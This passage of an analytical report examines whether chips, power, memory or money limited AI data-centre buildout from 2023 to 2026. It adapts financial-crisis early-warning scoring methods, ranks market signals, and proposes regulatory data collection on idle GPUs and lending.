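Observers claimed at least three shifts between 2023 and spring 2026. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that the company was so short of GPUs that it would prefer people to use its products less. In September TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said the bottleneck was packaging and expected it to last about 18 months. The shortage was probably real, but SemiAnalysis' price history starts only in the second half of 2023, too late to show whether rents could have been used to predict it. Rents for H100s on one-year contracts had dropped by a third by late 2024, slightly before Liu expected the shortage to end.

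Executives predicted a power shortage long before there was evidence of one. Elon Musk said in early 2024 that electricity would run short the following year, and Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April that energy would limit companies before they stopped wanting to spend. Satya Nadella's remark about chips he couldn't plug in came about 19 months later, in the same quarter as the big jump in GE Vernova's turbine contracts. The Texas queue grew earlier, but it grew in every period, so its growth is weak evidence of a shift.

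Power probably did not limit the whole industry in 2025. One-year H100 rents were below their depreciation line that October, which would be unlikely in a general shortage of working GPUs. The largest sites also kept growing on trend. Power probably did limit Microsoft then, but the claim that it limited everyone else remains unproven.

Memory contract prices gave the clearest warning of the three signals. They jumped in the fourth quarter of 2025, one to four months before one-year H100 rents passed $2 in late January. Microsoft quantified its higher component costs in April 2026, roughly four to six months after memory prices moved. Computing was certainly scarce that spring, but no public estimate shows whether the shortage made the largest training runs smaller.

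| Claimed limit | Dated statement | First signal to move | Timing | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 2023 | Altman, May 2023 | Unknown | Price history starts too late | Probably real |
| Power, 2025 | Musk, early 2024 | Turbine contracts, late 2025 | No lead over Nadella's remark | Likely for Microsoft, unproven for the industry |
| Memory and computing, spring 2026 | Microsoft, April 2026 | Memory contract prices, late 2025 | Four to six months before the statement | Real scarcity, unknown effect on the largest runs |

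Observers also worried about money a year too early. Semafor's *OpenAI's massive spending raises sustainability questions* (2025) reported in October that sceptics were asking where the money would come from, but added that capital markets "haven't said no to AI yet". The sceptics' concern was a false alarm for 2026, as was the rise in Oracle's CDS premium that autumn.

### Scoring a warning signal

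Economists who study financial crises have a standard way to score such records. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, examined 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. They chose a threshold for each indicator and counted a signal whenever the indicator crossed it. If a crisis followed within 24 months, the signal was good, and otherwise it was noise. Every month then belongs in one of four boxes:

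| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio divides the share of quiet months with a false alarm by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct signal. An indicator that signals at random scores about 1, and a useful one scores well below that.

We can try the same method on AI, using invented results for one indicator. There are 16 quarters from 2023 to 2026. If there were three shifts in that time and a good signal must come in one of the two quarters before each, six quarters should have signals and ten should not. An indicator that signals in four of the six and two of the ten has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.67, or 0.3, which looks excellent.

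If the analyst instead decides that power never became the binding constraint in 2025, two quarters move to the quiet column. If the indicator had signalled in both, it now has two correct signals out of four and four false alarms out of twelve. Reclassifying this one disputed event more than doubles the indicator's ratio, to 0.67.

Predicting all three shifts would be little evidence that an indicator works, because a coin toss has a one in eight chance of doing the same. In a list of 13 useless indicators, one or two would probably do so by luck. The 95% confidence interval for a hit rate of three out of three runs from 29% to 100%. Counting each company or country separately would add cases, but they would not be independent because they share suppliers and lenders.

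Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, add three requirements that matter to anyone who has to act on a signal. It should come at least a year and a half before a banking crisis, so that policy has time to work. It should remain stable as the crisis approaches, because officials rarely act on a first reading that may reverse. Officials should also be able to interpret it, since people tend to ignore warnings they can't explain.

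These criteria don't need a long record, so they are more useful for AI than a ratio. GPU rents usually fail on timing, since they give at most about a year's notice. Turbine down payments give enough notice, but most of the turbines are for customers outside AI. Credit spreads are fast and fairly persistent, but you can't tell from them whether a borrower's problem is its debt or a missing power line.

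### The case for money in autumn 2026

The claim that money had become the limit spread quickly in the second half of 2026. Stan (2026) made the claim in August in *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent*, when Nvidia had just recruited six investment firms to help finance its customers. Hoffman (2026) followed in October with *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, and Ma (2026) in early November with *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*. After the midterm elections, a Barron's article carried by Mint named capital and politics as the new chokepoint. On 30 November, Brill (2026), who runs investment-grade credit for North America at the fund manager Invesco, argued in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may set the pace of AI.

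Most complaints about scarce money don't compare it with other shortages, but Hock Tan, who heads the chip company Broadcom, made that comparison. Realtid's *Vd:ar pekar ut en möjlig flaskhals i AI-boomen* reports that he thought finance could become a bigger problem than chips, memory or electricity, because he expected new factories and power plants to ease those shortages gradually. He was forecasting the next few years rather than describing conditions in October 2026.

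The best evidence comes from lenders. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* draws on conversations with more than 30 people who finance data centres, who all said raising cash had become much harder within months. A large European bank was close to its lending limit for the sector, and selling existing loans to make room could take five months. Some insurers that share the risk on such loans had signalled much earlier that they were near their own limits. These limits ration credit, which makes them more informative than a high interest rate.

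Morgan Stanley disagreed about the main cause. It named "people, power, and politics" as the main constraints, according to Freedom Bunker's *People, Power And Politics* (2026), and had traced most delays to the grid, equipment, local politics and labour. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that in November the bank expected about 5 GW of American capacity to slip from 2028 to 2029, while the largest cloud companies broadly kept their spending plans. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Goldman Sachs thought only half of planned data centre capacity might be built in the near term, and lists mostly physical and political obstacles.

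Counts of delayed sites cannot show which constraint is binding. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground, but that count does not distinguish projects without a loan from those without a grid connection. First-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline, and they probably have trouble getting both.

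The two views are also compatible, because a physical delay can cause a shortage of money. Freedom Bunker's *Delayed Revenue, Delayed Cash Flow* (2026) relays Morgan Stanley's analysis of Lighthouse, a 1.3 GW campus in Wisconsin that Oracle will lease. The buildings are going up on time, but regulators made the application for the transmission lines start over, and full power may not arrive until mid-2028. Late power delays revenue, so Oracle has to carry its debts for longer. After S&P cut Oracle's rating, the utility also demanded more collateral. Oracle's spreads rose sharply that autumn, but the binding constraint at Lighthouse is power, because another billion dollars would not open the site any sooner.

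### Falling rents in late November

High GPU rental prices had been the best evidence that demand was strong, but some of them fell in November. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

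Part of the fall in GPU rents had a political cause. The US government had begun to require licences for advanced chips shipped to four South-East Asian countries and announced a clampdown on remote access for Chinese firms. Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese tenants therefore offered their GPUs to Americans, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. One index of B300 rents fell by 7% in under a month, to $7.19, but was still 58% higher than a year before. In the pattern table, falling rents suggest weak demand, but here the law kept away customers who wanted the GPUs.

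The indices were also inconsistent. EconoTimes reported weekly increases for the H100, H200 and B200 at the end of November, while Waters puts Ornn's H100 price 4.2% lower over a month. SpaceX's reduced price is still about twice what IREN gets per GPU-hour on its five-year contract. So computing remained expensive, and weak demand was a possible explanation to watch, but not the most likely one.

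Sales of AI services support this. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that companies spent $177 billion on these services in the first nine months of 2026, against $33 billion in all of 2025, according to the Barron's article. Menlo invests in AI companies, and its estimate doesn't measure whether customers earn a return on that spending, but demand would have to weaken a great deal before it became the limit.

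### Neoclouds: money, probably

For neoclouds, the signs of a money shortage pass most of the four tests. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* found that in the three months to early December, spreads on bonds from data centre projects widened by a median of 118 basis points, compared with 18 for major cloud companies. Spreads on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds widened by 557 basis points. In late October, the chief executive of Nebius described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed".

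The amount lenders will advance matters more than the rate they charge. Lenders who had covered 80% of a GPU's value in summer wanted to stop at 50% to 60% by November, according to a podcast interview that Waters cites. A neocloud with $1 billion of its own could then buy far fewer GPUs:

GPUs it can buy, in dollars = own money ÷ (1 − share lent)

| Share lent | Purchases with $1 billion of own money |
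| --- | --- |
| 80% | $5 billion |
| 60% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion |

Purchases fall by 50% to 60% even if the interest rate stays the same. These figures come secondhand from one person, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they fit what financiers told Bloomberg.

Costly workarounds are also common. Nebius was counting on customers to prepay as much as 85% of its planned 2027 spending. Nvidia, which has backed many neoclouds, told investors that many customers were growing faster than their balance sheets could support, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. But Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and promised to be "disciplined and selective", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

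Two similar projects help to rule out power as the main explanation. Reuters found that spreads widened by 61 basis points for a data centre leased to Amazon and by 290 for one leased to CoreWeave. Lenders to both projects face permit and electricity risks, but only CoreWeave is a weak tenant. Two bonds are a small sample, though, and the sites may differ in other ways.

A strong customer can also restore a neocloud's access to funding. CoreWeave expected to borrow over 90% of the cost of its next equipment purchases at 7% to 7.5%, with the chips as collateral, while its unsecured bonds yielded 17.5%. Waters describes a planned CoreWeave loan that depends on a contract with Meta. Funding is therefore scarce mainly for neoclouds whose customers are weak or not yet signed.

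One expected sign of a money shortage, a fall in Nvidia's sales to neoclouds, industry and other enterprises, had not yet appeared. These sales rose by 18% in the quarter to late October, according to Tom's Hardware. But CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale had all raised large sums in August and September, before lenders pulled back, and that money may have paid for these GPUs. If so, the rise supports the easing test, because more money led quickly to more chips. Sales over the next two quarters will be a much better check on whether money is short.

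### Hyperscalers: still mostly physical limits

Spreads for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft widened by a median of only 15 basis points in the same three months. *KI-Anleihen* (2026) reports that over the whole year, ten-year spreads rose by about 50 basis points for hyperscalers and about 20 for good industrial companies outside AI. That 30-point difference adds roughly two cents to the cost of an hour of GPU time. JPMorgan expects sales of highly rated AI bonds to grow from $368 billion in 2026 to about $450 billion in 2027, but it calls the estimate very tentative, and banks earn fees on such sales.

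Meta is the most likely exception. S&P lowered Meta's credit outlook to negative in October, and Meta said in a filing that it would be prudent to raise money before other companies took what was available, as Ma reports. Meta had enough money for its current needs but expected money to become scarce.

The physical evidence is stronger. According to Bryant, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that more chips were being made than there were places to put them. But Nvidia was still trying to secure more wafers, substrates and packaging, so chips had not become plentiful. Dünya reports that the bank did not expect the power shortage to disrupt the large chipmakers' 2027 outlook, which suggests that power will matter more in 2028. For clusters opening in 2027, chips and power seem about equally likely to be the limit.

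The following probabilities are judgments based on this evidence, not the output of a model. They apply to American clusters due to open in 2028.

| Limit | Neoclouds | Hyperscalers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 65% | 15% |
| Power, including permits and construction | 20% | 55% |
| Chips and memory | 5% | 20% |
| Weak demand | 10% | 10% |

A shortage of money at some developers cannot limit the size of the world's largest training run as long as another leading developer has both the money and the ambition for it. The chance that money limits the largest run of 2028 is therefore closer to the hyperscalers' 15% than to the neoclouds' 65%, perhaps 20%. Individual developers may face a higher risk. OpenAI had set out to raise $30 billion in autumn 2026 and had about $15 billion by mid-November, according to Waters, so its own runs could shrink even if the companies that host its computing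 have spare power.

Several reports due in early 2027 should change these numbers:

- If Meta or Alphabet gives a 2027 spending forecast in late January that is below its 2026 level and blames funding, money should rise from 15% to about 40% for hyperscalers.
- If Nvidia's February results show falling sales to neoclouds and rising sales to hyperscalers, money should rise to about 80% for neoclouds.
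- If weaker neoclouds can again borrow without a guarantee at single-digit rates, it should drop to about 40%.
- If two rental indices fall by another 20% by March, after the Asian GPUs have found new customers, weak demand should at least double in both columns.

### A ranking of the signals

The table scores each signal on the five questions, with 2 for a good answer, 1 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. The last column, which is not included in the total, shows how useful each signal is for identifying the binding constraint.

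| Signal | Publication lag | Lead | Few false alarms | Close to frontier training | Hard to distort | Total | Names the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed or reduced debt sales | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Medium |
| Satellite images of large sites | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Low |
| Reasons for spending revisions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | High, if other accounts agree |
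| Nvidia's commitments and inventories | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Medium |
| Capacity auction shortfalls | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Low |
| Turbine conversions and down payments | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Medium |
| GPU rents | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Low |
| CDS and bond spreads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Low |
| GPU delivery times and idle chips | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | High |
| Memory contract prices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Low |
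| Annual capex guidance | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Low |
| Transformer waits | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Low |
| Grid queue length | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Low |

Weighting the signals equally is crude, and a difference of one point means little. An analyst with time for only three signals should probably follow failed debt sales, the reasons companies give for changing their spending, and Nvidia's accounts, because each helps identify the binding constraint and can be checked at least once a quarter. Counts of idle chips would also belong on this list if anyone published them regularly.

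### What a wrong call costs

An official who acts on a false alarm adopts a remedy that does not work. If the government guarantees loans for data centres that lack power rather than money, taxpayers take on the risk and the training runs stay the same size. Missing a shift can lead a utility to build transmission lines for sites that nobody can finance, and its other customers may have to pay for them. If a constraint eases unnoticed, much larger models could arrive before safety testers have the staff to examine them.

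Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real shift. If the probability of a shift is p, acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives:

act if p > F ÷ (F + M)

The costs below are made up, but they show why one probability can justify some actions and not others.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed shift | Act above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
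| Ask companies for more data | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Move staff from grid permits to reviews of developers' finances | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Guarantee loans for data centres | 4 | 1 | 80% |

A 65% chance that money limits neoclouds would justify the first two actions but not the third. The 15% chance for hyperscalers would justify only the request for data.

### Data that only governments can compel

Some of the most useful figures exist already, in company records that outsiders can't see.

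| Data | What it would help to settle |
| --- | --- |
| GPUs delivered but not yet powered, by owner | Whether chips or power is scarcer |
| GPUs used for the largest run, for experiments and for customers | Whether a developer is hiding a shortage by moving GPUs between uses |
| Compute of each large training run | Whether a signal was a false alarm |
| Loans sought, granted and refused, with the share of the cost lent | Whether money is short or borrowers have stopped asking |
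| Cancellation rights and guarantees in computing contracts | Who runs short of money when a site is late |
| All grid applications by one developer, in every state | How much of a queue is duplicates |

Cancellation rights are important but easy to overlook. According to Bryant, Anthropic may be able to end a $44.6 billion contract with the neocloud Nscale without liability if Nscale delivers late. A delay of a few months in getting power could then cause a loan to fail, and a lender who knows this may refuse to make the loan.

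Companies are unlikely to disclose these figures voluntarily, since almost none of the Texas projects agreed to let the grid operator publish their individual answers. Regulators could protect commercial secrets by publishing only totals, such as the number of idle GPUs in each region.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order of 2023 required reports on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until the government revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule covers what kept a run from being larger. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt on companies' balance sheets. That total helps measure the risk to lenders, but it does not show which projects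 they turned down.

Companies could misreport idle chips or hide them with a partner, so regulators would need to check a buyer's count against a second source, for example by comparing it with the chipmaker's delivery records and the electricity each site draws. A quarterly report, due within six weeks, would probably be enough, since clusters take months to build.
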